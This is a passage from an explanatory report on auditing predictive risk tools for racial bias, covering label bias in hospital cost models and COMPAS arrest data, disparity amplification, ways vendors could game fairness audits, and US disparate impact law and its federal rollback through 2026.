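A recorded outcome can also mislead when it is accurate but measures the wrong thing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial tool that US hospitals use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The hospitals want to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the tool predicts the cost of each patient's care.

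The researchers linked the risk scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015 to their medical records and insurance claims. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to qualify automatically. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

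The study's averages for all patients show how costs concealed the difference in need.

| Average per patient per year | White | Black | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active chronic illnesses | 1.20 | 1.90 | +58% |
| Cost of care | $7,540 | $8,442 | +12% |
| Outpatient visits | 4.94 | 4.31 | −13% |
| Emergency visits | 0.19 | 0.35 | +84% |

Black patients had far more illness than white patients but cost only slightly more. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* attributes this to unequal access: white people are more likely to seek treatment than equally sick members of racial minorities, so their bills are higher. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, more of the spending on Black patients also went on emergencies, such as complications of diabetes, so equal spending did not mean equal need.

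In the example of Groups D and E, the records showed a difference between groups that did not exist, whereas here they hid most of a real one. An auditor who used cost as the outcome would conclude that the groups were nearly alike and that the hospital had little reason to enrol more Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculate that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Better record-keeping would not have removed the disparity, because the cost records were already accurate.

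### Outcomes that nobody observes

Some outcomes never enter the records. A court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if it releases them, and a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it lends to them. This problem, known as selective labels, can distort base rates even if police catch every offender.

Suppose Groups F and G each have 500 defendants at 60% risk and 500 at 20%. Judges can tell the higher-risk defendants from the lower-risk ones by interviewing them, but the auditor can't tell them apart from the records. The judges release everyone at 20% risk. They also release 400 of the 500 higher-risk defendants in Group F, but only 100 of the 500 in Group G.

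Of the 900 people released from Group F, 340 are rearrested, or 38%. Of the 600 released from Group G, 160 are rearrested, or 27%. Both groups have a true base rate of 40%, but Group G looks 11 points safer because the judges treated it more harshly. If the auditor used each group's recorded rate as the risk of every member, a lambda of 2 would allow a tool's FPR to be 22 points higher for Group F than for Group G.

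Selective labels can push the adjustment in the opposite direction from heavy policing, so an auditor who suspects both faults may not know which group the records favour. Fogliato and colleagues cite Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou's work on data that lack outcomes for defendants denied bail. Kallus and Zhou use the term "residual unfairness" for the unfairness that can remain in a tool after a developer uses such data to correct it.

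### How closely arrests track offending

The evidence of unequal recording is strongest for drug crimes. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white Americans were at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, but Black Americans were more than twice as likely to be arrested for doing so. This matters for COMPAS because its general score counts arrests for minor offences, where police have the most discretion.

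Many researchers consider arrests for violent crime more reliable, partly because the racial make-up of arrestees roughly matches that of the offenders whom victims describe in surveys. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tested this view on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each incident involved one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white. The table gives the share of incidents that led to an arrest.

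| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |

For all five crimes, white offenders were more likely to be arrested than Black offenders. The differences are small for murder and rape, and average only two points in comparisons of offenders within the same state. For assault and robbery they are large, and they conflict with the common assumption that arrests exaggerate Black offending.

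Much of the difference in arrest rates between Black and white offenders comes from where people live. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89% of the offenders were Black. In Nashville, 54% led to an arrest and 57% of the offenders were Black. Each city's police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates, but Memphis accounted for half of Tennessee's incidents with a Black offender and only 5% of those with a white one. Detroit had a similar effect on Michigan's figures.

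The researchers suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The data can't show which explanation is right. In a regression that controlled for the circumstances of each crime, there was almost no racial difference for assaults and a modest one for robbery. But the size and even the direction of the difference changed with the type of incident included, so the researchers warn against relying on any single estimate.

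An auditor who combined data from the two Tennessee cities could mistake a difference in the chance of arrest for a difference in offending. If 40% of defendants in each city went on to commit one simple assault, about 22% would have a new arrest in Nashville and 10% in Memphis. With a lambda of 2, that false difference would excuse an FPR about 22 points higher for defendants in Nashville. Repeat offending complicates the estimate, because each new offence is another chance to be caught. Someone who committed three assaults would have about a 90% chance of at least one arrest in Nashville and 59% in Memphis, if the chances of arrest for each assault were independent.

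The study covers only crimes that police knew about. In 2019, victims reported about two in five violent crimes, according to a national survey that the paper cites. The figures also count most Hispanic people as white, and some people arrested may have been innocent. The study is therefore good evidence that arrest rates vary widely by place and crime, but weak evidence of the exact correction an auditor should make.

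### How many hidden offences would change the result?

An auditor who doesn't know the true rate of offending can still calculate how wrong the records would have to be to change a conclusion. Fogliato and colleagues did this for COMPAS in their 2020 paper. They call people who reoffend without a new arrest "hidden recidivists." To simplify the calculation, they assume that police arrest no innocent people and that all hidden recidivists are white. The number of hidden recidivists can then represent the extra hidden offending among white defendants compared with Black defendants.

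The paper then considers whether the error-rate gaps would disappear if both groups really reoffended equally often. Equal rates would require that 296 of the 1,488 white defendants without a new arrest in ProPublica's table had reoffended undetected. The gaps would then depend on how many of those 296 COMPAS had flagged. When the paper's formulas are applied to ProPublica's counts, the FPR for Black defendants stays at 44.8% and the TPR at 72.0%.

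| Share of hidden recidivists flagged | White FPR | FPR gap | White TPR | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden recidivists (as recorded) | 23.5% | 21.4 points | 52.3% | 19.7 points |
| 0% | 29.3% | 15.6 points | 40.0% | 32.0 points |
| 40% | 19.3% | 25.5 points | 49.4% | 22.6 points |
| 100% | 4.4% | 40.4 points | 63.5% | 8.5 points |

Neither gap disappears in any row. The FPR gap shrinks only if COMPAS flagged fewer than 23.5% of the hidden recidivists, because removing them from the non-recidivists then raises the FPR of those who remain. The TPR gap shrinks only if COMPAS flagged more than 52.3% of them. If it flagged between 23.5% and 52.3%, both gaps grow.

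This weakens a common defence of COMPAS, that its unequal error rates merely reflect unequal base rates. If the difference in base rates came entirely from unequal recording, an FPR gap of at least 15 points would remain, with no difference in offending to explain it. The defence therefore depends heavily on how accurately arrest records reflect offending, which the calculation does not test.

The finding that COMPAS is calibrated by race is even more fragile. Fogliato and colleagues found no significant difference in recorded reoffending between Black and white defendants with the same score. But the difference would be significant if 20 more white defendants, all with a score of 8, had reoffended without being caught. When the researchers limited how many of these hidden recidivists could share one score, it took 30. They also built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing data. Judged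 by arrests, it overestimated the risk of white offenders, but it would pass as calibrated if 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest.

An auditor can add the same kind of check to the IJDI criterion. Suppose police catch 75% of Group D's offenders, so its true base rate is 30 ÷ 0.75, or 40%. If police also caught 75% of Group E's offenders, its true base rate would be 27%, and a lambda of 2 would allow a gap of about 27 points. If they caught 60%, the allowance would fall to 13 points. The observed 20-point gap is exactly justified if they caught two-thirds. A reader who thinks police caught a smaller share of Group E's offenders than that should reject the gap, even if they accept the choice of lambda.

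### Race and criminal history in the COMPAS data

Such a check covers only the outcome, but Bao and colleagues also list faults in how pretrial datasets such as COMPAS record race and criminal history. Officials often record the race they observe instead of asking, and racial categories are not stable, so some people may be in the wrong group. Criminal history consists of past arrests and convictions, which may reflect racial bias in earlier policing.

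Biased records are a particular problem for the IJDI criterion because the auditor uses them to estimate risk. Menghani and colleagues used prior offences in their risk model for COMPAS. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will have more past arrests and more new ones, even if they offend no more than anyone else. Past arrests will then predict new ones, and the model will assign these residents a high risk. Testing the model on more data from the same police force would not reveal the error, because those data would have the same bias.

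In response to criticisms by Bao and colleagues, *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) reports COMPAS results only as a technical comparison with earlier work and warns that the data do not reliably record who reoffended.

### Disparity amplification

Yeom and Tschantz (2021), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, propose a definition that does not depend on the records. They distinguish the recorded outcome from the construct, which is the quality a decision-maker really wants to predict, such as whether someone will reoffend. For a yes-or-no flag, a tool has disparity amplification if:

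gap in flag rates between groups > gap in the construct between groups

Only a difference in the underlying quality can justify a disparity, and only up to the size of that difference. Groups D and E offend at the same rate, but their flag rates differ by 20 percentage points, so the tool amplifies disparity whatever the arrest records contain.

The definition is strict enough that a tool with accurate risks and a single threshold can have disparity amplification. In Groups A and B, such a tool produced flag rates of 50% and 20%, a 30-point gap that is well above the 12-point difference in base rates. COMPAS flagged 59% of Black and 35% of white defendants, a gap of 24 points, so it would fail even if the recorded 12-point difference in base rates were entirely real. Yeom and Tschantz regard such results as a weakness of calibration, since a threshold can turn a small difference in scores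 into a large difference in decisions. Someone who defends a single threshold would instead conclude that the definition is too strict. Yeom and Tschantz themselves treat a failure as a reason to investigate.

They use the definition mainly to show what other fairness tests assume. If the records are accurate, equal error rates prevent disparity amplification, because the gap in flag rates equals the difference in base rates multiplied by TPR minus FPR, which cannot be more than 1. This guarantee fails if the records are wrong. A tool with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 20% in both groups, measured against arrests, would flag 32% of Group D and 28% of Group E, although the two groups offend equally often. Someone who believes the groups do not really differ should therefore require equal flag rates.

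In practice, the construct is usually unobservable. Police do not see most offences, and a university looking for successful students has to use a measurable proxy, such as graduation within six years. Yeom and Tschantz accept that this can make it impossible to test for disparity amplification directly. They suggest instead estimating alpha, the fraction of the recorded difference that is real, and allowing a gap in flag rates of at most alpha times the recorded difference. If half of Broward County's 12-point difference were real, the limit would be six points.

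An auditor could also multiply the IJDI allowance by alpha. With a lambda of 2 and an alpha of one half, a recorded base-rate difference of 10 points would justify a gap of 10 points instead of 20. This is only a rough correction, because unequal recording also affects the measured error rates. The choice of alpha is also open to dispute, as is the choice of lambda. Yeom and Tschantz propose setting alpha through social research and public dialogue. An alpha that is too high permits disparity amplification, and one that is too low rules out some accurate tools.

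### False differences and unjust ones

Alpha corrects for differences that exist only in the records, not for real differences that result from past injustice. Suppose police catch everyone who reoffends, and 30% of one group and 20% of another reoffend because schools and employers shut out the first group for decades. The recorded base rates are the same as those of Groups D and E, but alpha is now 1, so the adjustment applies in full.

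The remedies also differ. When the recorded difference is false, correcting the records will help an agency predict offending better and treat the groups more equally. When the difference is real, there is nothing in the records to correct, and the agency has to decide whether to act on a risk that injustice helped to create. Hellman describes this problem as compounding an injustice. Ignoring the difference would make the agency's predictions less accurate but might still be the right choice.

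It also matters whether a flag helps or harms the person flagged. Some of the extra illness among Black patients in the hospital study may result from unequal access to care, but it should still count because flagged patients get help. Yeom and Tschantz likewise accept that amplifying a disparity can be fair if it benefits an oppressed group and corrects a historical wrong.

A recorded difference between groups is often partly false and partly real. Heavy policing could inflate a group's arrest figures. It could also leave more of its members with criminal records, making it harder for them to find work and stay out of trouble. Surveys of victims and anonymous surveys about people's own offending can help estimate the false part, but determining how much of the real part is unjust requires evidence about history.

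### How to obtain a favourable audit

A company or agency that wants its tool to pass an audit can exploit several choices. The cases below show how much each choice can matter, but they are not evidence that anyone rigged one.

The hospital tool looked fair when judged by cost but not by illness, and the audit result for COMPAS also depends on the outcome chosen. Its general and violence scores have nearly equal FPR gaps, but recorded base rates differ much less between groups for violent arrests. Dividing each gap by the difference in base rates gives a rough break-even tolerance of 1.8 for the general score and 4 for the violence score. A vendor free to choose would submit the general score, even though its outcome includes the minor arrests that depend most on police discretion.

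Auditors can guard against this by naming the outcome before they calculate a gap and explaining why it measures what the decision is about. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, written for hospitals, includes the question of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs. Auditors can also compare several outcomes. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents AEquity, a method for doing this with little data. Its developers compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic illnesses as possible outcomes, using a sample of 1,024 patients (3% of those available) with equal numbers of Black and white patients. They report that a sample this small is enough to identify the least biased outcome.

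The choice of comparison group can change an audit's result. In Groups A and B, the gap in false positive rates (FPR) is 22.2 points and the break-even tolerance is 2.5, so the tool fails at a tolerance (lambda) of 2. Suppose the vendor adds 1,000 people at 1% risk to Group B's records, none of whom the tool flags. Group B's FPR falls from 11.1% to 4.7%, which widens the gap to 28.7 points. But the average risk among Group B members without the outcome falls much further, from 24.4% to 10.9%. The break-even tolerance therefore drops to about 1.3, and the tool passes at a lambda of 2, although it treats everyone as before.

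If the tolerance is fixed, the vendor could instead compare Group A with the overall average, which reduces the gap from 22.2 points to 12.1. An auditor can prevent both tricks by deciding in advance which groups to compare and including only people about whom the agency has a decision to make. They should also publish the rules for including people, since even an honest mistake can go unnoticed for years, like the one Barenstein found in ProPublica's file.

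A developer can train many versions of a tool and submit the one with the smallest gap. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) found that individual models trained on standard fairness datasets, including the COMPAS data, had radically different error rates for the same groups. Combining the predictions of many models trained on the COMPAS data produced a gap in false positive rates of only about two or three points. The researchers trained these models themselves and did not test the commercial COMPAS tool, but the results show that one model's result can be partly luck. An auditor should test the exact version the agency will use, ask how many others the developer tried, and repeat the audit after retraining.

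The auditor's own risk model needs similar care, because a model that exaggerates the difference in risk between groups also increases the allowance. Menghani and colleagues warn that too little data or the wrong type of model can bias the result. Someone independent of the vendor should estimate the risks with more than one type of model, and should also choose the control variables in any regression.

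In the scan by Menghani and colleagues, the verdict on COMPAS depended on lambda, so anyone who has seen the results can determine the verdict by choosing lambda. Fixing lambda in advance is a weak safeguard for a tool like COMPAS, whose error rates have been public since 2016, because the person choosing already knows at which values the tool would pass. For such a tool, people with no stake in it should choose lambda, and the auditor should report the break-even tolerance alongside the verdict.

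## How law decides whether a disparity is justified

In a disparate impact case, a US judge asks three questions instead of using a tolerance parameter: whether a particular practice caused the disparity, whether the practice serves a real need, and whether another practice would serve that need as well with less harm. A difference in base rates can affect the answers, but explaining a disparity is not enough to justify it. Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate impact law since April 2025, although Congress has not repealed it.

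### Griggs and the three-step test

The legal test began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). At one North Carolina power station, Duke Power had employed Black workers only in the labour department, where every job paid less than any job elsewhere in the plant. It later required a high-school diploma for the other departments. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII of the Civil Rights Act took effect, it added two aptitude tests. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The company had never studied whether the diploma or the tests predicted performance, and employees without diplomas were already doing jobs in those departments well.

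The Supreme Court accepted the finding that Duke Power had not meant to discriminate, but still ruled against the company. The Court held that Title VII forbids a requirement that excludes more Black than white applicants unless the employer can show that it relates to the job.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department lawyers who advise federal agencies, describes how the test changed. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court made these cases harder to win. Employers had only to produce evidence of a business reason, and workers had to persuade the court that it was inadequate. Congress reversed that part of the ruling in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into Title VII. A claim now has three steps:

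1. The worker proves that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer proves that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The Act does not define "job related" or "business necessity", so the result often depends on how strictly a court reads those terms. If nobody can separate the parts of a selection process, the Act lets a worker challenge the process as a whole. This could help someone challenging a model that combines hundreds of inputs.

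### Comparing people who qualify

Base rates first matter when a court chooses whom to compare. At the Alaskan salmon canneries in *Wards Cove*, most cannery workers were nonwhite and most people in the better-paid jobs were white. The cannery workers compared the racial makeup of the two groups. The Court rejected this comparison because the better-paid jobs included accountant, electrician and boat captain, for which few cannery workers had trained. The Court said the people in those jobs should instead be compared with people in the labour market who were qualified for them.

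The choice of pool can change the size of a disparity. *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977) was about intentional discrimination but used the same comparison. In a suburban school district, 1.8% of teachers were Black, compared with 15.4% in the surrounding area if it included the city of St Louis and 5.7% if it did not. The gap was about 14 percentage points with the city and about four without it, and the Supreme Court sent the case back for the lower court to decide which pool was right.

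A court cannot let the employer define the comparison pool by the requirement being challenged. If the pool in *Griggs* had included only people with diplomas, the diploma rule would have shown no disparity. This is the same included-variable bias that can distort a regression.

Comparing only qualified people does not always remove a disparity, even when base rates differ. Suppose an employer uses the tool from the invented example of Groups A and B to reject applicants who are likely to quit within a year. The qualified applicants are those who would have stayed. The tool's false positive rates are 33.3% for Group A and 11.1% for Group B, so it accepts 66.7% of qualified applicants in Group A and 88.9% in Group B. The employer would still have to justify the tool at the second step. In practice, courts can rarely make this comparison because nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would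 have stayed.

### A real difference is not a justification

*Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977) concerned Alabama's requirement that prison guards be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds. These minimums excluded about 41% of American women and less than 1% of men. The difference in size between men and women fully explained the disparity. Alabama argued that size indicated strength, but offered no evidence that guards of the required size did the job better. The Supreme Court said that a state that needs strong guards can test applicants' strength.

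Employers usually supply such evidence through a validation study. In 1978 four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The guidelines recognise three kinds of validity:

- **Criterion-related:** data show that scores predict or correlate with important parts of job performance.
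- **Content:** the test samples the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist.
- **Construct:** the test measures a trait that matters for the job.

A predictive model would normally need the first kind. The legal scholar Gail Heriot, whom the Office of Legal Counsel quotes, says the correlation must also be strong enough to justify the test's disparate impact. On this reading, a larger disparity requires better evidence. The IJDI criterion is similar in that it allows a larger gap when the difference in risk is larger. But the guidelines weigh the disparity against the test's predictive value, without setting a numerical threshold.

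A validation study is only as reliable as the outcome it records, because a test that accurately predicts a biased ranking will repeat the bias. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court rejected a study that compared test scores with supervisors' rankings of their workers, partly because the supervisors had used vague standards that each could interpret differently.

The US Supreme Court considered an undisputed base rate in *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). Women live longer than men on average, so the department's pensions cost more for female employees. The department therefore required women to contribute 14.84% more each month than men with the same salary. The Court accepted the life-expectancy figures but ruled that the higher contributions violated Title VII, which protects each individual from being treated as merely a member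 of a sex. It reasoned that many women die earlier than the average man.

*Manhart* was a disparate treatment case, because the department openly set contributions by sex. Business necessity is no defence to disparate treatment, so the ruling does not determine how much disparity a neutral rule may cause. In a footnote, the Court considered a rule under which everyone paid the same. Men as a group would then subsidise women, who collect their pensions for longer, but the Court saw no violation because any neutral practice will affect some groups more than others. The case shows that an accurate group average does not entitle an employer to charge people by group, but it offers little help to someone challenging a single threshold applied to everyone.

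### Why the four-fifths rule is not a tolerance

The Uniform Guidelines also contain the four-fifths rule, under which federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact. Fairness software often uses 0.8 as a pass mark, although the law has not set that tolerance for algorithms.

The four-fifths rule helps only with the first of the three steps. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), 58.1% of white candidates passed an exam for promotion to fire lieutenant in New Haven, Connecticut, compared with 31.6% of Black and 20% of Hispanic candidates. The Black pass rate was 54% of the white rate and the Hispanic rate was 34%, both well below the rule's 80% threshold. The Supreme Court still found no strong evidence that the city would have lost a disparate impact case. The exam appeared to be job-related, and there was no strong evidence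 that the city had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact.

An employer that meets the rule can still be liable. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency promoted 23% of Black candidates and 14% of white candidates. But candidates first had to pass a written exam, and 54% of Black candidates passed, compared with 80% of white candidates. The Court held that the favourable final result did not excuse the disparity in exam results.

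A fixed ratio also doesn't account for sample size. If an employer hires three of 10 women and four of 10 men, the ratio is 0.75, but hiring one more woman would close the gap. If it hires 4,200 of 10,000 women and 5,000 of 10,000 men, the ratio is an acceptable 0.84, but the gap is 11 times its standard error. Under the guidelines, agencies may pursue smaller differences that are statistically and practically significant, and may disregard larger ones based on small numbers.

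The rule can also miss large disparities in error rates, because its 80% threshold applies to favourable decisions. Suppose that, among people who should not be flagged, a tool flags 10% of one group and 2% of another. It leaves 90% and 98% unflagged, a ratio of 0.92, which passes the rule even though such people are five times as likely to be flagged in the first group. The rule also makes no allowance for base rates. The single accurate threshold in Groups A and B leaves 50% and 80% of people unflagged, a ratio of 0.63. At that ratio, an agency would ask the employer to justify the disparity, and the employer might be able to do so.

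### How lenders look for alternatives

Until July 2026, the federal rules on credit contained a similar test, called the effects test. The official commentary on those rules gave the example of a minimum income for an overdraft, which might exclude more women and minority applicants. A lender could probably keep the minimum if income was demonstrably related to creditworthiness for that amount of credit.

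Lenders that test their models for disparate impact usually start by comparing approval rates between groups. Outside mortgage lending, the law generally bars them from asking applicants' race, so they often infer it from names and addresses. They then record why each input should predict repayment. To find alternatives with smaller disparities, they remove or replace inputs, or retrain the model with different settings, and compare the accuracy and disparities of each version.

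Searching for a less discriminatory alternative matters more for algorithms than for a rule requiring a diploma, because a developer can easily build many models that are about equally accurate but differ in how they affect each group. A lender that keeps its first model may therefore produce a larger disparity than necessary, even if every input is relevant.

Deciding when an alternative is equally effective is difficult. The online lending platform Upstart had this problem when the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax monitored its model under an agreement with two advocacy groups. The monitoring ended in 2024 without agreement on how much accuracy Upstart should have to give up to reduce the disparity.

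Better information can sometimes reduce both mistakes and disparities, as in the earlier example where it separated the people at 60% risk in Groups A and B into those at 90% and those at 30%. If an assessment gave the employer that information, the employer would accept 75% of Group A and 90% of Group B, and the ratio of their acceptance rates would rise from 0.63 to 0.83. But if the assessment were expensive, the employer could argue that it was not an equally effective alternative. *Wards Cove* allows courts to consider cost, and the Office of Legal Counsel would give cost considerable weight.

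### Separate thresholds for different groups

Setting a different threshold for each group can reduce a gap in error rates, but this is illegal in hiring in the United States. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cutoffs on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, even if doing so would make error rates equal. Congress was responding to "race norming", in which state employment offices reported applicants' aptitude scores as percentiles within their own racial group.

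Setting a separate lending cutoff for each race would be disparate treatment. Courts and police forces are public bodies, so the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection applies to them. A government that classifies people by race must show that the classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose, and few policies pass this test. So it would be very hard to defend raising the COMPAS threshold for Black defendants alone, as Menghani and colleagues did in one of their corrections. Their method of correcting one subgroup at a time raises the same problem whenever race helps define the subgroup, but not when the subgroup is, say, everyone with more than five prior offences.

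Courts have been more willing to accept distinctions by sex when they improve a risk score. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant objected that COMPAS considered sex. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that considering sex promoted accuracy and did not violate his right to due process. The ruling is hard to reconcile with *Manhart*'s emphasis on individuals, but *Manhart* interpreted an employment statute that does not govern sentencing.

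*Ricci* limits what an employer can do once it has seen the results of a test. New Haven discarded its promotion exams because it feared a disparate impact suit, and the white and Hispanic firefighters who had expected promotion sued. The Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated against them because of race. Before an employer discards results because of race, it needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would be liable for disparate impact if it kept them.

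The Court added in *Ricci* that an employer may consider how to make a test fair to all groups while designing it. A developer who compares several models before anyone uses them therefore has a stronger legal position than one who changes the results afterwards. But the Court did not decide whether a developer may choose a model because it produces a smaller racial disparity.

### The federal retreat

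President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on 23 April 2025, telling agencies to give disparate impact enforcement a low priority. He objected in the order, which a Justice Department press release quotes, that such liability creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. The EEOC then decided to stop enforcing disparate impact claims under Title VII, according to a letter of protest from Scott, a Democratic member of Congress.

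The largest change to a regulation came in lending. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the effects test from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 21 July 2026. *12 CFR Part 1002* now carries a notice that the Act "does not recognize disparate-impact liability". The law firm Husch Blackwell reports that the CFPB adopted the rule as proposed despite roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.

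The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in May to overturn the rule. Two of them, BLDS and SolasAI, help lenders test their models, so they have a commercial interest in the case. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while it considers the case, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor. According to the blog, the case will probably reach the Supreme Court, which may well side with the CFPB because the credit statute lacks the wording about effects that supports disparate impact claims under other laws.

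In employment, the turning point was the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of 9 June 2026. It concludes that the EEOC's interpretation of Title VII is unconstitutional, and that the statute is valid only if disparate impact serves as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination. The Office proposes three limits:

- An employer need show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose.
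- The worker must prove that the specific practice, not some outside factor, caused the disparity.
- The worker must prove that an alternative has less impact and works equally well, including on cost.

The first limit would change the second step of the test most. The Office presumes that aptitude tests, criminal background checks, SAT scores and high-school graduation requirements are job-related, and would impose liability only for practices with "no plausible job-relatedness". Graduation requirements are the kind of rule that Duke Power lost over in *Griggs*. The Office distinguishes that case by pointing to signs of intentional discrimination, such as the company's segregated jobs and when it introduced the tests. But the Supreme Court decided *Griggs* on the premise that there was no discriminatory intent.

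The Office also considers the EEOC's validation rules unlawful because they require far more than this low standard. It counts 34 "essential" documentation requirements for a criterion-related study alone. Under its approach, an employer could defend a predictive model by giving a plausible reason why the scores should relate to the job, without testing whether they do.

Federal agencies soon acted on the opinion. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring rules, announced that it had removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its regulations in July. The EEOC plans to withdraw its own interpretation of the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the agency projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. In October, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White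 House for review. No final vote had become public by early December.

The EEOC withdrew its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records by a 2–1 vote on 28 October, according to Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. The guidance had warned employers that an arrest does not prove that someone committed an offence, and had advised them to consider how serious a conviction was, how long ago it happened and whether it mattered for the job. The EEOC says in its press release that employers need not abandon lawful practices they adopted because of the guidance.

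Other departments have made similar changes:

- **Federal funding:** in December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive its money, as the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* records.
- **Housing:** in January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed to remove its disparate impact rules.
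- **Schools:** the Education Department rescinded its rule in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
- **Consumer protection:** the Federal Trade Commission gave up such cases in August, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

The government may also stop collecting some of the data that reveal disparities. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have had to report their workers' sex, race and ethnicity by job category. In July the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending these reports. The agency called the data unnecessary for enforcement and burdensome to collect (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*).

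### The argument about race-based decisions

The administration's main argument is that liability for disparities pushes employers to make decisions by race. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that nearly every employer has reason to fear a lawsuit, because nearly every qualification affects some group more than another. In its view, validating a qualification is expensive and may not satisfy a court, so the safest response is to adjust hiring until the numbers look balanced, which means favouring some applicants because of their race. The Office argues that the government cannot pressure employers to do what the Constitution forbids the government itself to do.

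The Office's best example is *Ricci*, in which New Haven discarded an exam because of the racial pattern in the results. But the city lost, so the law already prohibited that response. The Office replies that the case shows how strong the pressure is, because the city gave in despite probably having a good defence. One case cannot show how often employers do this, and the opinion gives no figures.

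Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises a rebuttal that a group of former EEOC officials published on 1 July. They object that the Office presents no evidence for its claim about pressure on employers, and that it relies heavily on an opinion in *Ricci* that Justice Antonin Scalia wrote alone. They also argue that since 1964 Title VII has prohibited practices that "tend to deprive" people of job opportunities, whatever the employer's motive.

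The former officials worry that, in practice, unjustified barriers will survive, because employers who can presume that a requirement is job-related have little reason to check. They call disparate impact one of the few legal safeguards that make employers examine automated hiring tools, and warn that the opinion would let employers use such tools without validating them. Poor data may lead a model to reject good applicants from one group without anyone intending to discriminate, so a law that prohibits only intentional discrimination would probably not cover it.

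The Office's position also creates a problem for employers who want to reduce a disparity lawfully. Workers must identify a less discriminatory alternative to win a case, and an employer's refusal to adopt one counts as evidence of bad intent. But the Office also states that a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer could therefore face a claim whether it rejects a model with a smaller disparity or adopts it for that reason, and the opinion does not explain how to avoid both claims.

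### What remains in force

The opinion does not bind courts or private plaintiffs. Husch Blackwell advises employers to keep following the established test, because Title VII and the Supreme Court's rulings have not changed and workers can still sue. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California allowed disparate impact claims against a company whose software screens job applicants, and in 2025 let applicants aged 40 and over pursue age claims together. The Office of Legal Counsel expressly excludes age discrimination law from its analysis.

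In 2015 the Supreme Court held in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. Claims under the Act can therefore continue even if HUD withdraws its regulations (Kelly, 2026, *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations*). The Act applies to housing finance as well as sales and rentals, so mortgage applicants can still bring claims that other borrowers may have lost.

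Criminal defendants have much less protection. The Constitution does not prohibit a government practice merely because it affects one race more. Since 2001, private individuals have not been able to sue under the disparate impact rules for federally funded bodies, so only the government could enforce them, and the Justice Department has now removed its own rules. A Black defendant who objects to the false positive rate of a tool like COMPAS therefore has no obvious federal disparate impact claim.

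States can apply their own laws. In July 2025 the lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle Massachusetts's allegations about its student loan model. The model's inputs included the average default rate at the college an applicant had attended, and the state said this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Such a rate may be accurate for the college but give the wrong risk for many of its former students, as the postcode score did for Group C. Colorado will require employers to report workforce demographics to the state from July 2027, even if the federal reports end, according to the employment law firm Littler.

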